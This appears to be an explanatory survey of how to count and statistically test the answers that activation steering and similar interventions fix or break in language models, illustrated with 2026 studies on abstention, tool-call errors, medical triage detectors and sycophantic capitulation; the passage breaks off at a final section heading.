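Some answers change to "I don't know", and whether that is an improvement depends on how abstentions are scored. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. They called an error uncertain if, in five further attempts, the model gave the same wrong answer at most twice and never answered correctly. Steering turned an additional 44%, 30% and 18% of these uncertain errors into abstentions in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models,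 respectively. It also raised abstentions among answers that had been right, by 7, 3 and 1 percentage points.

Steering rarely produced new right answers, even on questions the model had answered correctly in at least one of the five attempts. Accuracy would fall with the lost right answers and would not rise with the abstentions, but someone who prefers an admission of ignorance to a false answer would see mostly improvements. Steering only where a detector fired reduced the loss of right answers from 7 points to 2 in the Llama model, but that rate covers all right answers, including those that were never steered.

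A bias score can improve because the model answers fewer questions, as it did in *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026). A direction meant to reduce social bias moved 23.1% of answers to "unknown" on questions where the context didn't settle the answer. It also moved 20.8% of answers to "unknown" on questions where the context did settle it and "unknown" was wrong. On questions about religion, accuracy in the settled cases fell from 48.4% to 8.4%.

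### Comparing with random directions

A net gain doesn't show that the chosen direction matters. Of the 293 examples on which Phi-3.5-mini's detectors fired, 200 were errors, so even a random disturbance had more wrong answers to fix than right ones to break. The researchers therefore repeated the test with random directions of the same size, applied to the same flagged examples, and with the chosen direction reversed:

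| Model | Chosen direction | Random directions | Reversed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | +55 | +14 | +14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +79 | +25 on average, at most +50 | +16 |
| Mistral-7B | +12 | +29 on average | +19 |

On Mistral-7B, the chosen direction gave +12, but 17 of 20 random directions and the reversed direction did at least as well. On Llama-3.1-8B, as many as 5 of 20 random directions matched the chosen one. Li and Li have only secondary records for these two models and suspect a problem with how they estimated the directions. They conclude that there is too little evidence that the direction caused the gains, but they don't rule out that a suitable direction exists.

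In Phi-3.5-mini, the result also depended on the layer and the kind of error. Adding the direction at a different layer gave +3, and adding a direction meant for another kind of error gave −17.

A further test ruled out the possibility that steering just makes a model more or less willing to use tools. On MetaTool, a test set with only two actions (call a tool or don't), the researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B to correct unnecessary calls and, separately, missed ones. The average net effect over five runs was +8.6 for unnecessary calls and +13.0 for missed ones.

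### Admit or decline

For three models, the researchers fixed every setting in advance, including the random directions, then evaluated each one on sealed test questions. They targeted only tool calls that the model should not have made. None of the 59 random directions matched the chosen one in any model.

A model had to meet ten conditions before the researchers would claim that steering had repaired this kind of error. Some check that the experiment ran properly, that there were at least 30 errors to study, and that the chosen direction beat the random ones. The target-hit rate had to be above 50%, and the overall break rate no higher than 5%. There was also a condition on what the researchers call the target gain:

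target gain = (fixes − differently wrong) / all errors of this kind

The target gain had to be positive, which is equivalent to a target-hit rate above 50%. All three measures also had to meet their limits at the unfavourable end of a 95% interval, so a promising result from a small sample wouldn't be enough.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of this kind | 87 | 124 | 96 |
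| Fixed | 38 | 37 | 17 |
| Differently wrong | 14 | 27 | 10 |
| Target-hit rate | 73% | 58% | 63% |
| Lower end of its interval | 60% | 46% | 44% |
| Breaks among touched right answers | 0 of 6 | 1 of 50 | 1 of 11 |
| Verdict | Admit | Decline | Decline |

Steering had almost the same net effect on the two Qwen3 models, at +40 and +39, but only the larger one passed. Not passing means that the evidence was too weak, not that the steering failed. The researchers estimate that confirming a true target-hit rate of 58% would take about 245 wrong answers that changed, and Qwen3-4B had 64.

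The early experiments have no formal verdicts because the researchers wrote the conditions later. Phi-3.5-mini's overall break rate of 19.7% is far above the 5% limit. When the researchers reviewed nine sets of results from across the project, all nine had a net gain, six also beat the controls, and only one met all ten conditions.

Even Qwen3-8B, the only model to pass, provides little evidence that steering a right answer is safe. The conditions use the break rate over all right answers, and steering broke none of Qwen3-8B's 211, but 205 of those were never steered. With only six steered, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no breaks even if the true rate were 39%. Li and Li kept the overall rate because they had committed to it before the test, and they acknowledge that none of the three models would pass if the rate counted only steered answers.

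## Which fixes and breaks did the intervention cause?

A fix or a break is a difference between two runs, and it can have causes other than the intervention. If a model's output is sampled randomly, some answers change when the model is run again. Adding any direction to the model's activations also changes some answers if the addition is large enough. Before crediting changes to the chosen intervention, a researcher needs to know how many would have happened anyway.

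### Running the model twice

Suppose that a model samples its answers and has a 0.7 probability of answering any question correctly, and that each attempt is independent. On 1,000 questions, it gets about 700 right and 300 wrong. If the researcher then runs it again and changes nothing, the expected results are:

fixes = 300 × 0.7 = 210

breaks = 700 × 0.3 = 210

The fix rate is 70%, the break rate is 30%, and the net effect is zero. A researcher who reran only the 300 errors would see 210 of them corrected and no breaks.

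A model with 70% accuracy can have less noise than this. If it always gets the same 700 questions right and the same 300 wrong, a rerun produces no fixes or breaks. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, a rerun has a (1 − p)p chance of producing a fix and a p(1 − p) chance of producing a break. These chances are equal, so fixes and breaks balance on average over any mix of questions. Both are most common when p is near 0.5.

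*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise in AI agents that make medical decisions. The study ran its main model ten times on each of 16 invented cases, with identical instructions, and recorded six yes/no decisions per run. Two runs of the same case disagreed on a decision in 8.7% of comparisons (374 of 4,320). The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. All the main model's disagreements came from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

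Bellibatlu and colleagues ran four models on their own computer. Greedy decoding (temperature 0), which always picks the top-scoring token, removed all disagreement between runs in three of them. Runs still disagreed in 2.7% of comparisons for the fourth, and in 2.3% for a model hosted by an outside company. A hosted service processes many users' requests together, which can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers and so how it rounds them. Taking the majority decision of five sampled runs removed only 39% of the noise in the main model.

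Greedy decoding can also misrepresent a system that samples its answers. If an intervention lowers the probability of the right answer to a yes/no question from 51% to 49%, the greedy answer becomes wrong and counts as a break, but a system that samples would answer correctly almost as often as before.

### Comparing an intervention with a rerun

If some randomness remains, the researcher can repeat the baseline run and count its fixes and breaks too. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, did this with a simulated robot arm. Their intervention briefly took control of the arm when it stalled, so it didn't touch the internals of a language model, but the counting works the same way. On one task, hitting a block with a hammer, they found:

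| | Plain rerun | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that became successes | 43.2% | 63.5% |
| Successes that became failures | 36.8% | 29.1% |

A rerun without the correction would have achieved about two-thirds of the apparent fix rate. The correction raised the success rate by 13.5 points from a baseline of 54.0%. Subtracting the rerun's fixes and breaks leaves that gain unchanged, because they cancel out on average, but it shows that the gain came from a fix rate about 20 points higher and a break rate about 8 points lower than the rerun's.

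It's tempting to compare only the total number of changes with the number in a rerun, but this can miss a real effect. Suppose an intervention raises the probability of a right answer from 0.5 to 0.6 on every question:

| | Fixes, share of all questions | Breaks, share of all questions | Total changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Intervention | 30% | 20% | 50% |

The totals are identical, although accuracy rises by ten points. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that if the intervention shifts the probability of a correct answer by δ, the expected share of changed answers is the average of the noise rates with and without the intervention, plus δ². A shift of 0.1 adds only one percentage point. The share of fixes minus the share of breaks has an expected value of δ, so it reveals a small effect much better.

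Even then, a researcher can't tell from one run with the intervention and one without which fixes it caused. In the example, 30% of the questions are fixes, but a rerun without the intervention would have produced nearly as many. To learn whether the intervention helps on one question, the researcher has to run that question many times with and without it. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend mixing the two kinds of run in random order and recording when each run happens, since a hosted model may change without notice.

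### Why a random disturbance breaks more than it fixes

Rerunning a model doesn't change its expected accuracy, but disrupting it enough to change its answers usually lowers accuracy, because most questions have one right answer and several wrong ones.

Suppose that a question has K options. A disturbance changes the answer with probability q, and the new answer is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 options. Every right answer that changes becomes wrong, but only one in K − 1 of the wrong answers that change becomes right. The break rate B and fix rate F are therefore:

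B = q

F = q/(K − 1)

With four options and q = 0.3, the disturbance breaks 30% of right answers and fixes 10% of wrong ones. If a model starts with 800 of 1,000 answers right, this causes 240 breaks and 20 fixes. With two options the rates are equal, but a model that is right more than half the time still loses accuracy. Breaks and fixes balance only if baseline accuracy is 1/K, the accuracy of random guessing.

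A break rate three times the fix rate may therefore reflect only the number of available answers. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found roughly this ratio when they asked two small models trivia questions and then challenged their answers. They used four scripted challenges, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
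|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong | 266 of 636 (41.8%) | 283 of 656 (43.1%) |
| Right answers withdrawn without a replacement | 9 of 636 (1.4%) | 54 of 656 (8.2%) |
| Wrong answers that became right | 17 of 136 (12.5%) | 19 of 136 (14.0%) |

This was a study of behaviour, in which the researchers changed the conversation rather than the activations. They used greedy decoding, so the changes in the model's answers didn't come from sampling. They warn that the two rates are "not directly symmetric", because there are many wrong answers to change to but only one right one.

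The formula above gives the same ratios for random switching among about four options. But trivia questions have no fixed list of options, and a model that switched to any conceivable answer would almost never pick the right one. The study doesn't measure how many plausible candidate answers each model had. It therefore shows that pushback did these models more harm than good, but it doesn't separate the effect of the models giving in to the user from the effect of there being more wrong answers than right ones.

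The raw counts also exaggerate the harm. The researchers deliberately chose mostly questions that the models had answered correctly, so about 82% of the answers were right before the pushback. In the full pool of questions, the models' accuracy was 47% and 56%. At those accuracies, the same fix and break rates would still give a net loss, but a smaller one.

### Random controls

A random control, such as the random directions in the SAKIKO tests, measures what any disturbance of similar size would do. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random directions, generated from recorded seeds to make them reproducible. For each pair of examples, it subtracts the effect of each random direction from the effect of the chosen one. A researcher can make a similar comparison for fixes and breaks by counting the examples that are right under the chosen direction and wrong under a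 random one, and the reverse.

A random direction can have a sizeable effect. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model towards or away from a category of story event labelled "social". At the two highest strengths tested, a random direction lowered the rate of that category by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. When the chosen direction was used to steer towards the category, the rate was still 23.7 and 33.9 points higher than with the random direction.

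One random direction is a weak control, since it may happen to be unusually harmful or harmless. If the chosen direction were no better than a random one, it would still have a 1 in 2 chance of beating a single control. With 20 random directions, its chance of beating all of them would be 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

Matching the length of a direction doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, because a model may be more sensitive in some directions than in others. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore used three kinds of control, with 20 directions of each kind for every setting tested:

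- Random directions had the same length as the chosen direction.
- Shuffled directions came from the usual recipe, but with the "with" and "without" labels swapped at random in each pair of training examples.
- Output-matched directions were random directions scaled until they changed next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the chosen direction did.

Over 109 settings in four models, the chosen directions shifted the probability of the targeted answer as intended, by 12.4 points on average. The averages for all three controls were close to zero. This is good evidence that the effects on behaviour came from the chosen directions and not from disturbance alone. It doesn't show that the controls were harmless, since increases and decreases can cancel out to give an average near zero.

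### Testing on new examples

A direction can also appear to work because the researcher tests it on the examples used to build it. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction in the activations that would separate conversations where the model gave up a right answer from those where it didn't. With 52 conversations from Qwen, the direction scored 0.81 on the data used to find it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It scored 0.53 on questions left out of the calculation.

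They left out whole questions because two conversations about the same question are nearly duplicates. They had decided in advance to try an intervention only if the score on left-out questions reached 0.70. With more data, the best scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, so they never tried one.

Choosing the strength of an intervention creates the same problem. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that have no real effect, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking successful. The chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The researcher should choose the layer and strength on one set of examples, then keep both unchanged while counting fixes and breaks on another set.

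Raj shows how much difference the second set can make. For each of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction, he looked for the strength that changed behaviour most without costing more than one point of accuracy on any of three general tests. To be cautious, he applied the limit to the unfavourable end of a 95% interval. In 32 combinations, no strength was both useful and within the limit. He then tested the other 24 on new examples:

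| | One-point limit | Three-point limit |
|---|---|---|
| Settings tested | 24 | 55 |
| Still changed behaviour as intended | 23 | 48 |
| Still within the accuracy limit | 9 | 44 |
| Both | 9 (37.5%) | 40 (72.7%) |

The intended effect barely shrank, from an average of 12.5 points on the first set to 12.4 on the second. The evidence that steering did little harm was much weaker on the second set. Raj acknowledges that some of the failures at the one-point limit may be due to the cautious intervals rather than real damage. But a researcher who had stopped after the first set would have called all 24 settings safe.

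### McNemar's test

Even on new examples, fixes may outnumber breaks by luck. The standard check is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It starts by assuming that the intervention doesn't change the probability of a right answer. A fix and a break are then equally likely, as in a rerun, so each changed example is like a fair coin toss.

Let n be the number of fixes plus breaks, and m the smaller of the two counts. The probability of exactly k heads in n fair tosses is C(n, k)/2ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n tosses. The p-value is the probability of an imbalance at least as large as the observed one, in either direction:

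p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]/2ⁿ

(If fixes and breaks are equal, p is 1.) For the mild intervention introduced earlier, with 20 fixes and no breaks, only the first term remains, so p = 2/2²⁰, or about one in 524,000. For the disruptive one, with 120 fixes and 100 breaks, the sum runs from 0 to 100 heads in 220 tosses:

| Fixes | Breaks | Net effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | +20 | 0.000002 |
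| 120 | 100 | +20 | 0.20 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | +200 | 0.00002 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

The first two interventions have the same net effect on the same 1,000 questions, but only the mild one gives convincing evidence of a real gain. The other made 120 fixes and 100 breaks, and a fair coin flipped 220 times would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

The test measures only whether fixes and breaks balance, so it can't show that harm is small. The third row has the same fix and break rates as the second on a test set ten times as large. The gain is clearly real, but the intervention still breaks 12.5% of right answers. In the last row, the p-value is at its maximum even though the intervention broke 100 answers. With greedy decoding on a deterministic system, those breaks would happen again on the same questions, so they aren't noise. The test then shows only whether a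 net gain or loss would be likely to appear on other questions from the same source.

In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found that this exact version of the test is too cautious. They compared it with alternatives in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. At the usual 5% threshold, the exact test's false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it was also likely to miss real effects. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In a medical example with 16 changes one way and 6 the other, the exact p-value is 0.053 and the mid-p value is 0.035. For 120 fixes and 100 breaks, the mid-p value is still about 0.18.

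McNemar's test also assumes that every example is independent. Sheng and colleagues ran each starting scene three times, and three attempts at one scene carry less information than attempts at three different scenes. They therefore relied on intervals from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws scenes at random from the data, keeping each scene's three attempts together, and recalculates the result. If a test set contains several rewordings of each question, the bootstrap needs to draw whole questions and keep their rewordings together.

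### When nothing breaks

The mild intervention broke none of the 800 right answers, but that doesn't prove that its true break rate is zero. If the intervention breaks each right answer independently with probability B, the chance of seeing no breaks in n of them is (1 − B)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of B at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − B)ⁿ = 0.05

B = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Right answers tested, none broken | 95% upper bound on the break rate |
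|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 800 | 0.4% |

For a selective intervention, n must count only the right answers it touched, such as the six on Qwen3-8B in the SAKIKO tests. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this bound for small drug trials and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no side effects. They also use the bound to work out how many patients a trial needs. Likewise, a researcher who wants to show that an intervention breaks fewer than 1% of right answers should test at least 299 of them, and more if any might break.

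### Checking results before the test is finished

The methods above assume that the researcher decided in advance how many examples to test. But researchers often check the results after 100 examples, then after 500, and stop once the results seem convincing. Each additional check raises the chance of a false positive.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* replaces the usual 95% interval in patching, ablation and similar experiments with a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true average. The researcher can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any point.

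The simplest version divides the permitted 5% error among all possible stopping points. After n examples, it allows an error of δₙ = 0.05 × 6/(π²n²), and these amounts add up to 5% over all n. For a score between 0 and 1, the interval extends on each side of the observed average by:

√(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n))

After 2,000 examples this is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the corresponding interval with a fixed sample size, so allowing early stopping more than doubles the width.

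A second version gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the true average, it simulates a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the interval excludes any value for which the gambler does. In a test on GPT-2 Small, the researcher patched 13 attention heads and measured how much of the clean-run behaviour returned. The betting method needed 102 prompts to establish an average recovery of at least 0.90, and the simple method needed 1,875.

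A researcher can apply this to fixes and breaks by scoring each fix as +1, each break as −1 and each unchanged outcome as 0, then rescaling the scores from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. Before rescaling, the average score is the share of examples fixed minus the share broken. A separate sequence can track the break rate, using only examples the model answered correctly before the intervention and scoring each break as 1 and every other outcome as 0.

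The method also lets researchers concentrate on examples where they expect failures. This would make the average look worse than it is, so they weight each result by the example's probability under the original sampling plan divided by its probability under the new one. Some sampling must still follow the original plan so that no weight becomes too large. If researchers test many components and report the best, they must limit the total chance of error across all of them. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, the simplest correction divides a 5% limit equally, allowing each head a 5%/144 chance of error, or about 0.035%.

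None of this corrects for a badly chosen score. The GPT-2 test clipped recovery to between 0 and 1, so a prompt where patching pushed the output the wrong way scored 0, the same as one where patching did nothing. After 357 prompts, the betting method established an average recovery of at least 0.95, but patching could still have pushed the output the wrong way on up to 5% of prompts.

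## Do interventions meant to correct errors do more good than harm?

When researchers apply a corrective intervention to every example, it often breaks about as many answers as it fixes. Interventions that act only on suspected errors have done better, but their success depends on how often the error detector flags correct answers.

### Missed hazards in medical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of correcting models that overlook medical hazards. They gave two models 400 patient messages and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of these described a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an overdose. The other 200 came from real patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and only 12 described a hazard. Three physicians labelled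 each message.

One model was Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs. It passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, whose values a user can overwrite. The other was Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model. Without any intervention, Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%) and raised false alarms on 78 of the 256 harmless messages, while Qwen detected 65 hazards (45%) and raised 40 false alarms.

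Qwen's activations contained more information about hazards than its answers did. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell hazards from harmless messages. Its AUROC was 0.982, so it scored a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless message 98.2% of the time.

The researchers subtract the 45.1% detection rate from the probe's AUROC and report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behaviour. But AUROC and detection rate measure different things. Accuracy can be compared directly, and it was 96% for the probe and 70% for Qwen's answers. The test set may also have favoured the probe, because most hazardous messages came from the physician and most harmless ones from real patients. A classifier using only the source of each message would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

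### Fixes and breaks for each method

In this study, a fix is a hazard that the model misses without the intervention but detects with it, and a break is a hazard that the model detects without the intervention but misses with it.

For Steerling-8B, the researchers overwrote the 20 concepts most closely linked to each type of hazard. For Qwen, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned features. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and clamped the top 20, holding each at its average value on detected hazards.

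They also added a direction to Qwen's activations at the last token:

v = mean activation on detected hazards − mean activation on missed hazards

They scaled v to length 1 and tested it at layers 22 and 23. The paper calls the layer 22 version activation patching, but both versions are steering because they add a fixed direction rather than copying an activation from another run.

| Intervention | Fixes | Breaks | Net effect |
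|---|---|---|---|
| **Steerling-8B** (85 missed, 47 detected) | | | |
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 | −8 |
| Hazard concepts set high | 19 | 24 | −5 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 | −3 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** (79 missed, 65 detected) | | | |
| Autoencoder features clamped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 | 5 | +11 |
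| Direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 | 4 | +15 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 | 9 | −6 |

The Steerling-8B counts cover only the hazards the physician wrote. Setting hazard concepts to zero did no better than setting random ones to zero (p = 0.84), so the changes probably had little to do with what the concepts represent.

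The paper gives the net effect of setting hazard concepts to zero as −33.2 percentage points. This is the fix rate (20.0% of 85 missed hazards) minus the break rate (53.2% of 47 detected hazards), but the two rates have different denominators. Counted in cases, the net loss was 8 out of 132, or 6.1 points. The choice of calculation also changes which intervention looks best. Setting the hazard concepts high looks best when the rates are subtracted (−28.8 points, against −31.1 for random concepts), but random concepts look best when cases are counted (−3, against −5). In the same table, the paper gives the net effects for Qwen as numbers of cases.

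Clamping the autoencoder features changed none of Qwen's outputs, even at twice the usual values. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But an intervention that never took effect, for example because of a coding error, would also leave the outputs unchanged. The researchers could have told these explanations apart by checking whether the output scores changed at all.

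At strength 1, steering and the random direction each produced a few fixes and an equal number of breaks. Some of these changes may have come from the switch in decoding method, because the researchers sampled the baseline answers but used greedy decoding for the steered ones.

The results at higher strengths are more promising. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would occur about 0.3% of the time. At strength 5, the layer 23 direction gained 10 cases while the random direction lost 6. But the researchers reached their four-hour computing limit before testing a random direction at strength 10, so the best result has no matched control. They also calculated the direction from the same hazards they tested it on and tried five strengths, both of which could have exaggerated the gain.

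### Harmless messages and missed wording

The counts of fixes and breaks cover only hazardous messages. The paper reports false alarms in the baseline run but not under any intervention, so it doesn't show how many harmless messages the models newly flagged. An intervention that made a model flag every message as a hazard would fix every miss and break nothing by these counts.

In the baseline run, Qwen correctly cleared 216 harmless messages. With steering at strength 10, it caught 15 more hazards, so overall accuracy would fall if false alarms rose by 16, about 7% of those 216 messages. A clinic might still accept the trade, since missing an emergency is usually worse than checking a harmless message, but it would need to know the number of false alarms to decide.

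The researchers judged the models' written answers by searching for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor". The search overlooked advice addressed to a care coordinator, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A broader search raised Qwen's baseline detections from 65 to 105 of the 144 hazards, so about half of the 79 apparent misses were probably not misses.

Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias their estimates, because they used the same search with and without steering. But steering can change a model's wording. If it changed "contact the patient's healthcare provider" to "call your doctor", the search would count a fix even though the advice was essentially the same. They applied the broader search only to baseline answers, so it's unclear how many of the 19 fixes were real.

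The study shows that a probe can read information that these interventions largely failed to use to improve the model's answers. The researchers think this is partly because hazard knowledge is distributed across the network. Their results are weaker evidence that such interventions can't correct errors, because the strongest ones produced a net gain on hazards but were tested without the controls needed to interpret that gain.

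### Directions that affect right answers too

An intervention can fix most errors and still do more harm than good. In the sign-error study, Agarwal and colleagues subtracted a "minus" direction from Llama-3.3-70B's activations as it solved calculus problems. This flipped 21 of 26 wrong minus signs, but also all 24 correct ones they tested. On matrix problems, it broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs.

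General disturbance of the models doesn't explain these results, since a random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs across all models. The direction represented "minus", whether or not a minus was correct. To correct mistakes with it, a researcher would need another way to tell which minus signs are wrong.

### How a detector's errors set the break rate

One remedy is to intervene only where a detector flags a likely error, as the SAKIKO procedure does with tool calls. The detector can still miss an error, which then goes uncorrected, or flag a right answer, which the intervention may then make wrong.

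Let r be the share of baseline errors on which the detector fires, and s the share of right answers on which it fires. Let f be the fix rate among touched errors, and b the break rate among touched right answers. The overall rates are then:

F = r × f

B = s × b

With baseline accuracy a, the change in accuracy is:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)rf − asb

For a net gain, the detector and the intervention together must satisfy:

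(r/s) × (f/b) > a/(1 − a)

A detector that fires at random fires on the same share of errors as of right answers (r = s). It reduces fixes and breaks in the same proportion, so it can shrink a net loss but can't turn it into a gain. A useful detector fires on a larger share of errors than of right answers, and the more accurate the model is, the larger that difference has to be. AUROC alone doesn't determine r and s, because both depend on the threshold at which the detector fires.

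A detector is also harder to use when the cases it looks for are rare. *VERS* aimed to avoid steering during useful self-checks, but only 1.8% of the model's episodes of doubt corrected a wrong answer. At that rate, even a fairly good detector will mostly raise false alarms.

### A detector for medical errors

The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, describes a system that monitors a model's activations as the model writes. Ant Group tested a version called SingProbe-Med on AntAngelMed, a medical model with 100 billion parameters. The intervention changes only the scores of possible next tokens, not the activations.

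To change the scores, the system uses a second version of the model, which the researchers trained to give harmful medical advice. When the detector fires, both versions score the same possible next tokens, and the system combines the scores:

new score = original score + α × (original score − harmful version's score)

This lowers the relative score of tokens that the harmful version favours. In the main test, α was 2, and the system considered only the original model's 50 highest-scoring tokens.

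The researchers classified each answer as safe, erroneous or uncertain. The intervention turned 12.6% of erroneous answers into safe ones and another 12.5% into uncertain ones. It also made 1.8% of safe answers erroneous or uncertain. Among answers where the detector had fired, the intervention made 15.2% of the erroneous ones safe and damaged 6.8% of the safe ones.

Dividing the overall rates by these touched rates shows that the detector fired on 83% of erroneous answers (12.58/15.22) and 27% of safe ones (1.84/6.78). The overall break rate was low because the detector did not fire on most safe answers and the intervention broke only a minority of those it touched.

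Ant Group doesn't give the number of safe and erroneous answers, so the net effect is unknown. For illustration, suppose there were 8,000 safe answers, 2,000 erroneous ones and no uncertain ones. The table below uses the rates from the main test and from a separate test of the detector at stricter thresholds. It assumes the fix and break rates among touched answers are the same at every threshold, which may not be true.

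| Setting | Errors touched | Safe answers touched | Fixes | Breaks | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 100% | 100% | 304 | 542 | −238 |
| Main test | 83% | 27% | 252 | 147 | +105 |
| 10% false alarms | 52% | 10% | 157 | 54 | +103 |
| 5% false alarms | 32% | 5% | 99 | 27 | +72 |
| 1% false alarms | 12% | 1% | 36 | 5 | +31 |

In this example, the detector turns a large net loss into a net gain. Lowering the false alarm rate from 27%, the main setting, to 10% barely changes the net effect, because it prevents 93 breaks but loses 95 fixes. If one break counts as much as two fixes, the weighted net effect is −42 at 27% and +49 at 10%. The best threshold therefore depends on how much a break matters relative to a fix.

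Ant Group also compared the detector with a version that intervened on every answer, using five non-medical benchmarks and one medical benchmark, HealthBench. Intervening every time lowered the average score on a mathematics competition from 66.7% to 60.0%, and lowered scores on four of the other five benchmarks. With the detector, the system never intervened on the non-medical benchmarks, so their scores didn't change. On HealthBench, it intervened on 4.7% of examples and the score rose from 88.8 to 90.1.

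### Steering when a probe disagrees with the answer

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, used a detector to control a change to the model's activations. Their task tests whether a model can keep track of information in its prompt. Each prompt pairs six nouns with six actions (an invented example is "garden: measure"). After 256 tokens of code-like filler, the model must give the action paired with one of the nouns.

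A probe predicts the correct action from the activation at the last token. The researchers intervene only if this prediction differs from the model's answer. They steer the activation away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, then run the remaining layers. The procedure can be used without knowing the correct answer.

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. The published rates and the 400 test examples per model imply these counts:

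| Model | Baseline accuracy | Fixes | Breaks | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 181 | 9 | +172 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 175 | 27 | +148 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 130 | 21 | +109 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 75 | 30 | +45 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 84 | 46 | +38 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 30 | 14 | +16 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% | 17 | 9 | +8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 23 | 20 | +3 |

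In Qwen2.5-14B, the intervention fixed more than half of the errors and broke only 5.6% of the right answers. But accuracy barely changed, because there were 356 right answers and only 44 errors.

Under this design, every false alarm steers the model from a right answer towards a wrong one, because the probe must be wrong whenever it disagrees with a right answer. The intervention can't break a larger share of all right answers than the share on which the probe is wrong, but it can break a very large share of the right answers it acts on. In Qwen2.5-14B, it acted on at most 27 right answers and broke 20 of them.

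Stronger steering can break more right answers. At four times the original strength, DeepSeek-Coder kept 46% of its right answers, down from 86%, and its accuracy gain shrank from 4.0 to 1.5 points. The share of right answers kept also fell in Qwen2.5-7B, but not in the other six models.

The researchers then replaced the probe's prediction with the correct answer. They never applied this intervention to right answers, so it broke none. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of errors fixed rose from 31% to 94%, which suggests the probe had been the main limit. In DeepSeek-Coder it rose only from 10% to 18%, so even a perfect probe wouldn't have helped much. Changes of the same size in random directions fixed between 2% and 18% of errors across the eight models.

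A separate experiment compared intervening every time with intervening only when the detector fired. Here the researchers left the activations alone and added the probe's prediction to the prompt:

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Every example | Only flagged examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 21.5% | 61.7% | 56.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.8% | 47.7% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 27.9% | 68.7% | 69.8% |
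| OLMo-2-7B | 69.9% | 82.0% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.1% | 86.7% | 89.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 94.1% | 88.8% | 91.4% |

The detector helped all three models that started at about 70% accuracy or higher, which had many right answers to protect. It reduced the gain in the two Pythia models, which had few right answers to protect. In the most accurate model, even the selective version lowered accuracy.

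These results show that steering can use information that a probe finds in the activations, but only on an artificial task with one-word answers. Ravulapalli and colleagues point out that they chose a separate target for each example, whereas Basu and colleagues used one direction for all hazards. They didn't test their method on the triage messages. With a fixed layer and strength, the method fixed at most 18.9% of errors on four smaller models from outside the Pythia family.

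### Replacing a few output tokens

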